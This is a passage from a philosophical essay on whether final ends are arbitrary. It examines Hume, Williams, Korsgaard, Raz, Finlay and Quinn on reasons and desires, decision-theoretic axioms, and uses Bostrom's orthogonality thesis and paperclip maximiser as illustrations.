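# Whether Ends Are Arbitrary: Final Goals, Reasons and the Origins of Drives

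## What "arbitrary" can mean when said of an end

An end is something an agent pursues, such as a meal or a cure for a disease. Philosophers have long argued over whether reason can show that one end is better than another, or can only find ways to reach the ends an agent already has. Biologists and psychologists study how people and animals come to want what they want. Both questions matter to artificial intelligence research, where designers give a system an end or train it in ways that may leave it with one. Writers in all these fields call ends "arbitrary", but they mean several different things by the word.

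### Ends, drives and reasons

The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a woman who wants her car keys so that she can drive to the supermarket for chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate, she no longer needs the keys, so she takes them out of her pocket and orders a chocolate pizza. Having the keys was an *instrumental end*, something she pursued because it helped her reach another end. Eating chocolate, on the simplest reading, was a *final end*, something she pursued for its own sake. Writers on AI usually call a final end a "terminal goal" or "terminal value".

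The essay gives the distinction a precise form in a small model of decision. A woman's sister has pneumonia, and she must decide whether to give her penicillin. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. A separate function gives the probability of each outcome after each action. The expected utility of an action A, summed over the possible outcomes O, is

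EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

If her sister's chance of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, these are also the expected utilities of giving and withholding the drug, so she gives it. Now suppose she comes to believe that penicillin makes pneumonia worse, and the two probabilities swap. The expected utilities swap too, so she withholds the drug, although her utility function has not changed. Unlike her wish for her sister to live, her wish to give penicillin depended on her beliefs about its effects.

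The dispute about arbitrariness begins with the formula's inputs, the numbers 1 and 0. No step of the calculation is a reason to give the sister's survival the higher number, and someone who swapped the two numbers could still calculate correctly.

A final end need not override all others. The woman in the example would withhold the penicillin if her sister's recovery somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, but she would still want her sister to live for its own sake. People also misjudge which of their ends are final. Someone who wants to ban guns in order to reduce crime may think that reducing crime is a final end, until she notices that she wants it because it would save lives.

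A *drive* is a standing disposition that moves an agent towards some outcomes, whether or not the agent has endorsed it. A patient told not to drink before an operation still feels thirsty, even if she agrees with the order. Some AI researchers use the word more loosely, as when Stephen Omohundro wrote of "basic drives" in advanced AI systems, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) found the term misleading because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that most people have instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but one would not normally say that they have a drive to do it.

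A *normative reason* counts in favour of an action or an end, whereas a cause only explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates part of this distinction with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. His profits would then be her *motivating reason*, the reason for which she acts, but they would not count in favour of the tax. Other facts may help explain her action without being reasons of either kind, such as her being tired that week and giving way to an adviser. In *Opting*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit assigns causes to the physical level, motives to the psychological and reasons to the logical. The body's loss of water causes thirst. The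 fact that drinking will keep the person alive seems to be a normative reason to drink, but physiology could not establish that it is one.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a fact a normative reason. On a simple desire-based view, a fact is a reason for an action if it helps to explain how the action would achieve something the agent desires. If Ronnie wants to dance, the fact that there will be dancing at the party is a reason for him to go. On a value-based view, the action has to achieve something good, so a value-based theorist can ask whether the object of a final end is worth having. On the simple desire-based view, some of an agent's desires may support others, but nothing outside those desires supports the set as a whole.

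In this debate, *intelligence* usually means instrumental rationality, which Bostrom describes as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. The woman who hears the news and orders a pizza shows a little of it. A burglar who plans a faultless robbery shows more, even if robbery is wrong. Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" in stating his main claim because some philosophers use it in a sense that allows a person to be irrational in what she wants as well as in how she tries to get it.

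### Four senses

An end is *contingent* if the agent, or a similar agent, could have lacked it. It is *ungrounded* if no normative reason favours it over its alternatives. It is *picked* if someone selected it at will with no ground for preferring it, and *patternless* if no systematic cause explains its presence. None of these three stronger descriptions follows from an end's being contingent, though it is easy to assume that one does.

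An end is arbitrary in the sense of "ungrounded" if there are no reasons for it. An end can be contingent, meaning that its holder might not have had it, without being ungrounded. A woman who believes that smoking causes cancer might have grown up where nobody told her so, but that doesn't weaken the evidence for her belief. Similarly, there can be reasons for an end that its holder might have lacked. It may be true that all final ends are ungrounded, but the fact that people could have had different ones isn't enough to show it.

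The gap between "contingent" and "picked" is easiest to see in language. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure (1916), in *Course in General Linguistics*, called the word an arbitrary sign because nothing in the idea of a sister ties it to the sounds of the French *sœur*. Other languages use other sounds and do just as well. He added that "arbitrary" should not suggest a choice left to the speaker, since an individual cannot change a sign once a community has established it. He meant "unmotivated". So the sounds are contingent, and nothing about sisters favours them over other sounds, yet no speaker picked them. (Whatever someone has picked, on the other hand, is ungrounded by definition, because to pick something is to take it without a ground.)

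Motives can be contingent without being "patternless". Bostrom writes that it would not be very surprising if an intelligent alien, known only to have evolved, had motives related to food, air, temperature, injury, predators or the protection of offspring. These motives are contingent, because an artificial mind could lack all of them, but they have a systematic cause in evolution. Without such a cause, people would have no basis for guessing the alien's motives.

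### Three cases

The table applies the four senses to relieving thirst, taking one of two identical tins of soup, and an imaginary machine whose only final end is to make paperclips. Bostrom offers the machine as an easily conceivable artificial intelligence that would maximise the number of paperclips in its "future lightcone", the whole region of space and time that its actions could ever affect. The clips are not meant for holding paper or for sale. Unlike the other two cases, taking the tin is an instrumental end, a step towards soup. It is included as the plainest everyday example of selecting something without an evident ground.

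| End | Contingent? | Ungrounded? | Picked? | Patternless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relieving thirst | Yes; an artificial mind could lack it | Disputed; depends on whether value or desire is the source of reasons | No | No; evolution explains it |
| Taking this tin and leaving its twin | Yes | Disputed; a bare liking for one tin may be a reason | Disputed, for the same reason | Disputed; chance may settle one purchase, yet many purchases show a pattern |
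| Making paperclips | Yes; the machine could have counted grains of sand | Yes for the end itself; disputed whether wanting clips gives the machine a reason to make them | Not by the machine, possibly by its builder | Not if someone designed it that way; the example leaves its origin open |

A value-based theorist will say that relief from thirst is good, and that this favours seeking it. A simple desire-based theorist has to look to the person's other desires, and there are usually plenty. Someone who wants to see her children tomorrow has a reason to drink today. But that support is instrumental, and we can then ask what supports her desire to see her children. The paperclip maker has no second desire to support its first, and a universe of unused clips is hard to count as good, so its end is ungrounded on either view. The two views disagree about whether the machine has a reason to bend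 wire, which it does if desires are enough to generate reasons.

The tins raise a different difficulty because they share all their intrinsic features, so no valuable feature favours one over the other. The blog post *Desiring Thisness* (2008) describes how the philosopher Ruth Chang uses such a case against value-based theories. She suggests that a shopper may simply "feel like" this tin rather than that one, and feel a pull towards the particular object. Whether the shopper picked the tin, in the sense defined above, depends on whether that pull is a reason, which would give her a ground for her choice, or only a cause.

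Whether such selections are patternless is an empirical question. *Choices from Identical Options*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, reports six studies of people choosing among identical things. When a supermarket stocked a product in four identical rows, 71 per cent of purchases came from the middle two rows and 29 per cent from the outer two, whereas indifference to position would give an even split. People also avoided the ends when they chose a bathroom stall or marked a box on a questionnaire. *Position effects in choice from simultaneous displays* likewise notes that shoppers favour bottles in the middle of a shelf, though diners favour dishes at the beginning or end of a menu listing. These results do not transfer directly to a choice between two tins, which has no middle option, but they show that people with no reason to prefer one item can still select in a regular way.

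*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence for the other side. The researchers showed 18 people pairs of charities. In some trials a key press decided which charity would receive $1,000; in others each charity received $500 either way. Participants' choices agreed with their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time when the choice mattered and 52 per cent, close to chance, when it did not. Before the inconsequential presses, the researchers also recorded a slow build-up of electrical activity over the scalp, the "readiness potential", which they did not reliably find before the consequential ones. They model it as random fluctuations that accumulate until they cross a threshold and trigger the movement. The recordings fit that model but do not prove it. If the model is right, noise may determine which tin one shopper takes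 on one evening, while the layout of the shelf affects the odds over thousands of purchases. The answer in the table would then depend on whether one means a single purchase or the overall pattern.

### "An agent can choose any goal"

Calling an end arbitrary is ambiguous. It may mean only that, for any goal, an agent with that goal is possible. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes this kind of claim, holding that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. When he writes that possible agents "can freely vary" in both respects, he is describing the range of possible designs, which doesn't imply that any agent within that range is free to choose its own goals.

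Or the sentence may mean that a given agent can take up a task. A woman who doesn't care about cards can play a game with her nephew, try hard to win for an hour and then forget the score. During the game she plans as though winning mattered for its own sake, but she is playing to please him and would lose on purpose if he burst into tears. Her final ends are the same after the game as before it.

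A much more ambitious claim is that an agent can decide what to care about finally. Ullmann-Margalit describes something close to this, which she calls "opting", a choice that a person knows is irrevocable and likely to transform her own beliefs and utilities. Such choices are unusual, and some people may never face one. Ullmann-Margalit's tentative examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved, and a gifted young person choosing between careers as a concert pianist and a mathematician. Such a decision may well change what someone cares about, but it is less clear that she chose to care about the new things. She may have chosen a life that then changed her. Ullmann-Margalit also distinguishes opting from conversion, in which the person feels compelled and sees no alternative.

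Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. Building both a paperclip maker and a sand counter would show that both agents are possible, but it would not give either machine the power to exchange its end for the other's.

A discussion on an online forum about rationality shows how people can mix up these readings. One participant says that rationality can tell him how to achieve his goals but not which terminal goals to pick. Another replies that nobody picks terminal goals, because an agent starts out with them. This second participant agrees that they are arbitrary in the sense that they could be anything, but adds that there is a fact about which ones each agent has. Someone else objects that this only describes where goals come from, leaves open what anyone should do, and overlooks that people change their values. The second participant's two claims are compatible,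 but the objector is right that neither settles which ends have reasons in their favour.

The "ungrounded" column of the table depends on whether reason can rank final ends and, if it cannot, on how many ends the demand for consistency would still exclude. A person who hopes to choose her final ends needs to know what she could base the choice on other than ends she already has. The "patternless" column requires an account of where the drives of animals and people come from, and of what training does to an AI system. Two further questions are whether learning that an end could have been different gives its holder any reason to give it up, and whether an agent that became far more intelligent would keep the ends it started with.

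## Hume's argument that reason cannot set ends, and the replies

The woman deciding about penicillin could work out which action would probably keep her sister alive, but no step of her calculation gave her that goal. David Hume argued that all reasoning has this limit. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. He used "passion" for desires and aversions as well as emotions, so the conclusion covers final ends.

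### Two arguments in the *Treatise*

Hume's first argument is about what causes action, and his second is about what can be true or false.

1. Reason works in two ways. It finds relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and it finds matters of fact, chiefly what causes what.
2. Relations between ideas move nobody by themselves. A merchant adds up his account with someone because he wants to pay a debt, and without some such purpose the total would make no difference to what he does.
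3. Knowledge of causes moves a person only if she already cares about the cause or the effect. The prospect of pain or pleasure produces an aversion or an attraction, which then spreads to whatever she believes will bring the pain or pleasure about.
4. So reason alone never produces an act of will.
5. Only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse.
6. So reason, which has no impulse of its own, cannot hold back a passion.

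This argument led Hume to his best-known remark, that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". If the argument works, it establishes something about causes, but not yet that a passion can't be mistaken. A man's fear of spiders, for example, could be groundless even if he can't reason himself out of it.

Hume's other argument is that a passion cannot conflict with reason because it cannot be false. To be contrary to reason, he says, is to be contrary to truth, and only something that represents the world can be contrary to truth. A belief that a bottle holds gin represents the facts, so it can misrepresent them, but a passion represents nothing. Hume says his anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or more than five foot high does.

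The claim about anger is hard to believe, because people are angry with someone and about something. Many later Humeans drop it and say that a desire has an object but is not meant to match the facts. They often borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his list, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record and a desire is like the list. Someone who wants peace during a war has an unsatisfied desire, but she is not mistaken about whether there is a war.

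This repair preserves the conclusion that desires are never false. Whether they can still go against reason depends on what reason is. Later in the *Treatise*, Hume defines reason as the discovery of truth or falsehood, and if it is nothing more than that, desires cannot go against it. But Joseph Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, takes rationality to involve perceiving and responding to normative reasons. On that account, a desire could go against reason without being false, because there might be no normative reason to want its object.

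Christine Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, makes the related argument that doubts about whether reason can motivate people depend on a prior doubt about whether pure practical reason has any content that could guide action. Steps 2 and 3 of Hume's argument consider only arithmetic and causal knowledge. If reason also contained a principle about what to do, those steps would not show that a rational person couldn't be moved by it. She is right that the argument needs its first step, which is a list that might be incomplete. But showing that it might be incomplete does not identify what is missing, which is what defenders of her view try to do.

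### The scratched finger

Hume illustrates his conclusion with three preferences that he says are not contrary to reason. A man might prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, or prefer what he admits is his lesser good to his greater good.

Hume claims only that none of these preferences has to involve a false judgement. He would find fault with a man who let the world end because he mistakenly expected to survive and enjoy his unscratched finger. Hume allows that people loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. Strictly, he thinks, the judgement is at fault in both cases. Reason can't oppose a desire, but it can alter one by correcting the judgement, and the passion then gives way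 without a struggle. For example, someone may long for a piece of fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, but the longing stops once he is convinced that it doesn't.

He does not say that the preference for the finger is morally acceptable. In the third book of the *Treatise* he traces moral judgement to sentiment, so he can call such a man monstrous as readily as anyone else can. Nor does he say that the man has a reason to let the world go. If a passion involves no mistake, he writes, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn it", and this applies equally to someone who would gladly take the scratch. People sometimes read him as a champion of self-interest, but the other two examples rule that out, because neither self-sacrifice nor knowing imprudence is contrary to reason on his view. (Derek Parfit later invented an odder case of imprudence, a man who doesn't care about pain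 that will fall on a future Tuesday.)

Hume's claim that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger doesn't imply that such a preference is likely, or that people choose their preferences. He says that nature implanted certain instincts in us, among them benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children. These are often so calm that people mistake them for reason. When someone resists an angry impulse because she loves her children, she may think reason has overcome passion, but Hume would say that a calm passion has overcome a violent one. This is a fair answer to the objection that people plainly experience conflicts between reason and passion, although the experience alone can't show whether he or his opponent has described it correctly. Writers on AI who borrow the scratched-finger example usually need only the claim that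 a clear-thinking agent could have such a preference.

### Gin, petrol and the limits of deliberation

Hume gives reason little role in determining ends. In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1979) keeps the spirit of Hume's view but gives reason a considerably larger role. He distinguishes two readings of the sentence "A has a reason to do this". On the *internal* reading, it is true only if doing the thing would serve one of A's motives. On the *external* reading, it can be true whatever A's motives are.

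The simplest internal theory is the desire-based view on which Ronnie, who wants to dance, has a reason to go to the party. Williams calls it "sub-Humean" and thinks it too simple. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and his belief explain why, and he acts rationally relative to that belief. But it would be very odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol. Williams concludes that the man only thinks he has a reason, because a desire gives no reason for an action if the desire itself depends on a false belief, or if the person falsely believes that the action would satisfy it.

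Learning that the bottle holds petrol does not change the man's final end. He wanted the contents as a means to a gin and tonic, which he still wants. Williams thinks deliberation can do more than correct mistakes about means. He calls a person's motives her "subjective motivational set", or S, and includes in it habits of evaluation, emotional reactions, loyalties and projects as well as desires in the ordinary sense. Through deliberation, a person may find an order in which she can satisfy two desires that seemed to compete, or decide which matters more to her. She may also want an entertaining evening and have to work out what would make it entertaining. This is a question about what her end consists in, because the evening out would itself be the entertainment rather than a cause of it.

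A deliberator may also use her imagination. A woman who has wanted to be famous for its own sake since she was a girl might picture in detail being recognised by strangers every time she leaves the house, and find that she no longer wants to be famous. She may have had no false belief that anyone could have corrected. Williams would say that deliberation has removed an element of her S, and it can add elements in the same way. He admits that this leaves the limits of rational deliberation vague, with no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, but he regards the vagueness as a merit of the theory.

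Even so, deliberation has to start from something already in S. Williams discusses a person who needs a medicine but has no interest in taking it. We often suspect that he must want to be well at some level. But if he really has no such motive, his indifference does not depend on a false belief, and he could not come to have the motive by deliberating from his other motives, then he has no reason, in the internal sense, to take the medicine.

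Some reply that a person with no motive to do something can still have an external reason to do it, one that holds whether or not it moves him. Williams argues against external reasons using Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues roughly that if something is a reason for acting, it must be possible for someone to act for that reason, and the reason must then help to explain the action. An external reason could not explain Owen's joining up by itself, since it is supposed to hold whether or not it moves him. He would have to come to believe that family honour is a reason to join, and with that belief he would acquire a new motive. But his family's rhetoric might have talked him into the belief. The defender of external reasons needs him to have reached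 it by thinking correctly, and so has to claim that rational deliberation would bring him to this motive whatever motives he began with. Williams replies that Owen would then have nothing to deliberate *from*, and that if some existing motive did lead him there, he already had an internal reason.

Philosophers disagree even about what this argument is. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* sets out four versions of the usual reading, lists the weaknesses of each and proposes a different reading. Korsgaard's point about Hume also applies to the version just given. The reply that Owen has nothing to deliberate from assumes that sound deliberation must start from a prior desire. Someone who thinks every rational agent must accept certain principles can say that everyone can deliberate from those. Williams doesn't prove that there are no such principles. He says he sees no reason to think the conditions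 could be met, and he leaves the burden of proof with his opponents. So a Kantian could accept that reasons must connect with the agent's motives by sound deliberation, and still hold that some ends are rationally required of everyone.

Williams does make it plausible that calling someone irrational is often the wrong criticism. We can tell a man that he is cruel or selfish, and that things would be better if he were not. But if nothing he cares about would lead him to change, Williams calls it "bluff" to insist that he is also irrational.

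### Why take the means?

Hume argues that a desire cannot be contrary to reason. Many of his followers go further and say that a desire gives its owner a reason to satisfy it, or that reason requires her to take the means to satisfying it. They end up with the doctrine, defined in Christoph Fehige's *Instrumentalism*, that people can choose means more or less rationally but that ends themselves can't be more or less rational.

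Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) argues that this combination is unstable. In her example, a woman who has resolved to overcome her fear of roller-coasters walks away in terror when the moment comes. A Humean would like to say that she has failed to take the means to her end, but has difficulty saying so in this case.

1. A requirement can guide people only if it is possible to violate it.
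2. Suppose a person's end is whatever she most wants at the time, and that her action shows what this is. Then the woman's end, at that moment, was to get away. She took the means to it, and by this standard everyone always does.
3. Suppose instead that riding the roller-coaster is still her end, although a stronger desire has carried her off. Then something must give that end authority over her strongest desire.
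4. Whatever gives it authority is a normative principle about ends. So there can be no requirement to take the means unless there are also principles that direct people to adopt certain ends.

The best Humean answer accepts the conditional in step 4 but uses it to argue in the other direction. There are no required ends, so reason doesn't require anyone to take the means either. Stephen Finlay (2023) defends this position in *Against All Reason?* by testing several formulations of the supposed requirement. On one formulation, a person who desires something must either do what she believes necessary to get it or stop desiring it. But suppose someone values world peace and believes that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. Nobody could reasonably demand that she either start killing or stop valuing peace. Finlay therefore replaces desire with intention, so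 that a person who *intends* an end and believes that some action is necessary for it must either intend the action or give up the end.

Finlay says this version is reasonable but impossible to violate. He imagines a smoker who resolves never to light another cigarette, then later knowingly lights one. Finlay cannot conceive of the man doing this while still intending never to smoke again. He must have dropped the intention, changed it ("this will be the last"), or deceived himself about it. Likewise, the woman at the roller-coaster is no longer resolved to ride when she turns away. Finlay thinks philosophers have confused several principles with one another. Some would be unreasonable to impose and the rest are impossible to violate, so none is a command of reason.

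Raz and Finlay disagree about whether someone can intend an end without intending the necessary means. Raz imagines a woman who says that she has resolved to buy a certain car, that she knows she can't buy it without making an offer, and that she never intends to make one. He considers her irrational, whereas Finlay would say that she doesn't intend to buy the car. Raz partly agrees with Finlay about simple ends. If Raz does not reach for the glass on his desk, it is doubtful that drinking from it now is one of his ends. But he argues that a large ambition shows itself over years in feelings, beliefs and plans as well as in action, and that a person may keep feeling guilty and torn about it while doing nothing. Finlay answers that people also feel guilt over things they merely wish for.

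Raz's *Instrumental Rationality* (2005), a reply to his critics, describes another smoker, who believes he can give up only by stopping outright and is still working up the nerve to do it. Raz says that this man has the goal but does not yet intend the means. Finlay could count him as intending to stop at some point, since he can smoke one more cigarette today and still have given up by next week. The more distant the end, the more the dispute seems to depend on how strictly one uses the word "intend".

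Finlay still has to explain why people say "you ought to" about means. He holds that every "ought" is relative to some end. Telling someone that she ought to read a certain book if she wants to understand rationalism informs her that the book would serve that purpose. She can easily fail to do what she ought in this sense, because she may not know about the book. In his view, the desire for the end itself makes it matter whether she takes the means. He writes that failure matters "to that desire itself", which can only be a figurative way of saying that a person who wants an end will usually mind missing it.

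A Humean who gives this answer can no longer claim that reason supports efficiency but not morality. Finlay accepts this. He suggests that when people call an action irrational, they usually mean that a passing urge has beaten a stable desire, as when an enraged footballer commits a foul and loses his team the match he badly wanted to win. They are criticising the action from the standpoint of the stable desire. Korsgaard goes further in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), arguing that someone who always let dread or dullness divert her from her ends would never will anything, and that there would then be no agent apart from the impulses. Finlay replies that this would at most show that a person must follow through some of the time. He adds that someone might be content not to be a unified self of this kind, as some Buddhists recommend.

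### The would-be murderer

Raz argues against the Humean that if having an end gave a person a reason to pursue it, a man could create a reason to buy poison by making it his goal to kill someone. Raz thinks the man would have no reason to buy it, not even a weak one that other reasons outweigh. Merely desiring something does not provide such a reason either. People want many things that they have no intention of pursuing, and R. Jay Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees that there is no genuine requirement to take the means to what one merely happens to desire.

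Raz instead says that reasons for taking means come from whatever makes the result worth having. When a person has an undefeated reason to do something, she also has a reason to follow one of the plans that would make it possible. He calls this the *facilitative principle*, which does not refer to her ends. His example is Annabel, who has a two-year-old but cares only about her career. She has a reason to feed the child, and therefore a reason to buy food, even though feeding the child is not one of her ends.

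But if the murderer has no reason to buy poison, it is puzzling that he seems irrational when he resolves to kill and then dithers. Raz discusses a solution that he attributes to John Broome. On this view, a person ought to satisfy the conditional "if she has the end, she takes the means", but it doesn't follow that she ought to take the means, because she could satisfy the conditional equally well by giving up the end. Raz objects that buying the poison would satisfy it too, so if the murderer has a reason to satisfy the conditional, he also has a reason to buy the poison.

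Raz argues that the dithering murderer violates no reason but functions badly as an agent, although in this case the failure is fortunate. The same weakness can stop a teacher who cares about teaching her students well from commenting on their essays, and it can stop another teacher from coming to care even though he believes he should. Because the same fault can affect the choice of both ends and means, Raz concludes that no special kind of rationality deals with means. The supposed existence of one is the "myth" in his title.

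A Humean has two replies to the murder case. One is to say, using Finlay's relative "ought", that the man ought to buy poison relative to the end of killing. This is true but a weak reply, because Raz's claim is that nothing counts in favour of buying the poison, even if it would serve the man's purpose.

The other reply is that the murderer does have a reason, and that saying so sounds wrong only because it suggests the reason is a weighty one. The philosopher Mark Schroeder observes that when someone says there is a reason to do something, listeners assume the speaker means a fairly weighty reason. Raz himself relies on this observation in answering Broome, who had objected that, on the facilitative principle, a person with a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon has a reason to kill himself, since that would prevent the hunger. Raz answers that there may be such a reason, but that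 it would not be worth mentioning in the circumstances. If he can say this about suicide, a Humean can try saying it about the poison. The cases differ, however, in that the murderer may want his victim dead more than he wants anything else. If the strength of a desire fixes the weight of the reason, his reason is very weighty. A Humean who gives this reply has to separate the weight of a reason from the strength of the desire, as Schroeder did in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007).

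The murder case is strong evidence against the view that every end gives a reason of corresponding weight. It doesn't count against Hume, who never held that view. Raz still allows people's actual goals to affect what they have reason to do, provided the goals are worthwhile. A stamp collector has a reason to buy a rare stamp that would be pointless for anyone else to own. For someone who has set out to run a marathon every day in August, today's run matters in a way it wouldn't for someone who only wanted to try one.

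### The radio man and the saucer of mud

The badness of murder may colour people's reactions to a desire for it. Warren Quinn uses a harmless example in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993). He imagines being in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do it to hear anything or for any other purpose, and he sees nothing good in a radio's being on. Quinn cannot see how this state would give him even a slight reason to turn on a radio within easy reach. He concludes that desires, understood as dispositions to act, do not give reasons, and that a person's reasons come from the good she sees in what she wants.

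Anscombe had asked a similar question in *Intention*. Suppose a man says that he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. People will probably try to find out what attracts him about it, such as whether it symbolizes something or delights him. If he rejects every suggestion and insists that he just wants it, Anscombe thinks that we no longer understand what he means by "want". It would be enough for him to say that he likes the smell. She requires only that he see something desirable in the mud, even if it isn't worth having.

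Quinn grants that the radio man has a desire, at least as many of his opponents define the word, but denies that it gives him a reason. Anscombe doubts that the mud man has described a desire at all. A Humean can raise the same doubt against Quinn and reply that the radio man has something more like a tic, because his state lacks the structure of a real desire. Hume said that an attraction to something makes a person look in every direction for whatever is connected with it as cause or effect. A man who really wanted radios to be on would buy batteries and worry about power cuts. He would be pleased to find a silent radio he could switch on, and sorry to have to leave one off. Quinn's description includes none of this, nor any of the evaluations and emotional reactions that Williams includes in a person's motivational set.

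The reply is good but limited, as we can see by adding the missing features to the example. Suppose the man plans his walks to pass shops with radios in the window, aches when he sees a silent one and feels relief when it comes on. Most people will then be more willing to say that he has a reason to turn it on. But Quinn's defender can say that his reason comes from the good of relieving an ache. To rule out that explanation, suppose instead that he feels no ache or relief, and only plans and persists. He then starts to look compulsive, and it is again doubtful whether he has a reason.

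The main issue is whether a Humean can find a version of the radio case in which the man has a reason and wanting alone provides it. Her best candidate is probably someone who is *for* radios being on, as a collector is for having the complete set. Such a man would say that he sees something in it. Anscombe and Quinn take this to mean that he thinks the thing good in some way, which raises the question of whether he is right. A Humean takes it to be more of the same attitude, so that seeing something in radios is already valuing them. The example can't settle which reading is correct, because both sides describe the man in the same words.

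Quinn's radio man example does show that having a drive is not enough to give anyone a reason, and a careful Humean can agree. Thirst is a poor example of a bare drive because it is unpleasant and people mind it. If thirst were only a tendency to walk towards water, it would give no reason to do so, just as the radio man's tendency to turn on radios gives him none.

### Which ends come out arbitrary

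These philosophers disagree about only one of the senses of "arbitrary" set out earlier, "ungrounded". Hume thinks final ends are ungrounded because he thinks the understanding cannot justify one passion over another once both are free of false belief. He does not support the idea that ends are picked or patternless, since he traces many of them to shared instincts. Finlay also thinks that no end has support independent of all desires, although one end can be better than another relative to something else a person wants.

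Williams accepts that nothing outside a person's motives supports them as a whole, but he argues that many individual ends are not arbitrary. A person has a reason for an end if it would survive full information, vivid imagination and comparison with everything else they care about, even if someone with different motives might have no reason to share it.

Korsgaard holds that some ends are grounded. If people ever ought to take the means to their ends, she argues, there must be principles that direct them to adopt certain ends. She also denies that these ends are contingent in the sense that a fully rational agent could happen to lack them.

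Raz thinks the answer depends on the end. In his view, there are reasons to feed a child whether or not Annabel cares about it, and no reasons to kill an innocent man, even for someone who badly wants to. He allows that choosing between worthwhile ends can be something close to picking. A person choosing between collecting stamps and playing all of Beethoven's piano sonatas may find that neither has the better case, and her choice then shows tastes that are not themselves reasons.

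Quinn thinks nothing grounds the radio man's drive, and denies that having it gives him any reason to act on it. Anscombe would accept that a man can want things that are in fact worthless, but she doubts that he could want something for its own sake while seeing nothing desirable about it.

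## What consistency requires of ends and what it leaves open

Hume's remark about the scratched finger concerns one preference at a time. Someone could accept that no preference is irrational by itself and still think that some combinations are, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. John Broome, in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), calls this person a moderate Humean. The combinations that a moderate Humean considers irrational include those that decision theory rules out. An extreme Humean thinks that no combination is irrational. The moderate view seems to offer a way of criticising people's ends without claiming that any end is better than another, so it matters how many ends would escape that criticism.

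### Four axioms and a utility function

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a proof that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if to maximise expected utility. The conditions apply to *prospects*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

1. *Completeness*: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
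2. *Transitivity*: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z.
3. *Independence*: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
4. *Continuity*: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z can be close enough to a certainty of X for her to prefer it to Y, and close enough to a certainty of Z for her to prefer Y to it.

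If her preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function U such that she likes prospect X at least as much as prospect Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves her preferences unchanged, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the temperature unchanged.

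In the penicillin example the utilities came first and the woman's choice followed from them. The theorem starts from her preferences and derives the numbers. Suppose there are now three possible outcomes: her sister recovers fully (A), survives with damaged lungs (B) or dies (C). She prefers A to B and B to C. She is also indifferent between B for certain and a risky treatment with a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C. We can set U(A) = 1 and U(C) = 0, since the scale and zero point are ours to choose. Her indifference then fixes the remaining number:

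U(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

Utilities of 60, 45 and 10 would describe her just as well, because 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45.

Suppose a second woman wants the sister dead. Her utilities are V(A) = 0, V(B) = 0.3 and V(C) = 1, which are the first woman's utilities subtracted from 1. She prefers C to B and B to A, and she is indifferent between B and the same risky treatment, because 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Since the probabilities in any prospect add up to 1, her expected utility for it is always 1 minus the first woman's. So whenever the first woman prefers one prospect to another, the second has the opposite preference, and they are indifferent in exactly the same cases. If one of them satisfies the axioms, so does the other, which means the axioms do not favour an end over its opposite.

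Anyone who thinks the second woman irrational must therefore appeal to something besides the axioms. Some philosophers hope a richer notion of coherence will be enough. Julia Markovits argues in *Moral Reason* that immoral action is necessarily inconsistent. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, replies that she has not shown this. In his view, a neo-Humean can hold that some possible agents have most reason to act immorally without any inconsistency. The example of the mirror-image woman supports his view, at least as far as the consistency of preferences goes.

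### The money pump

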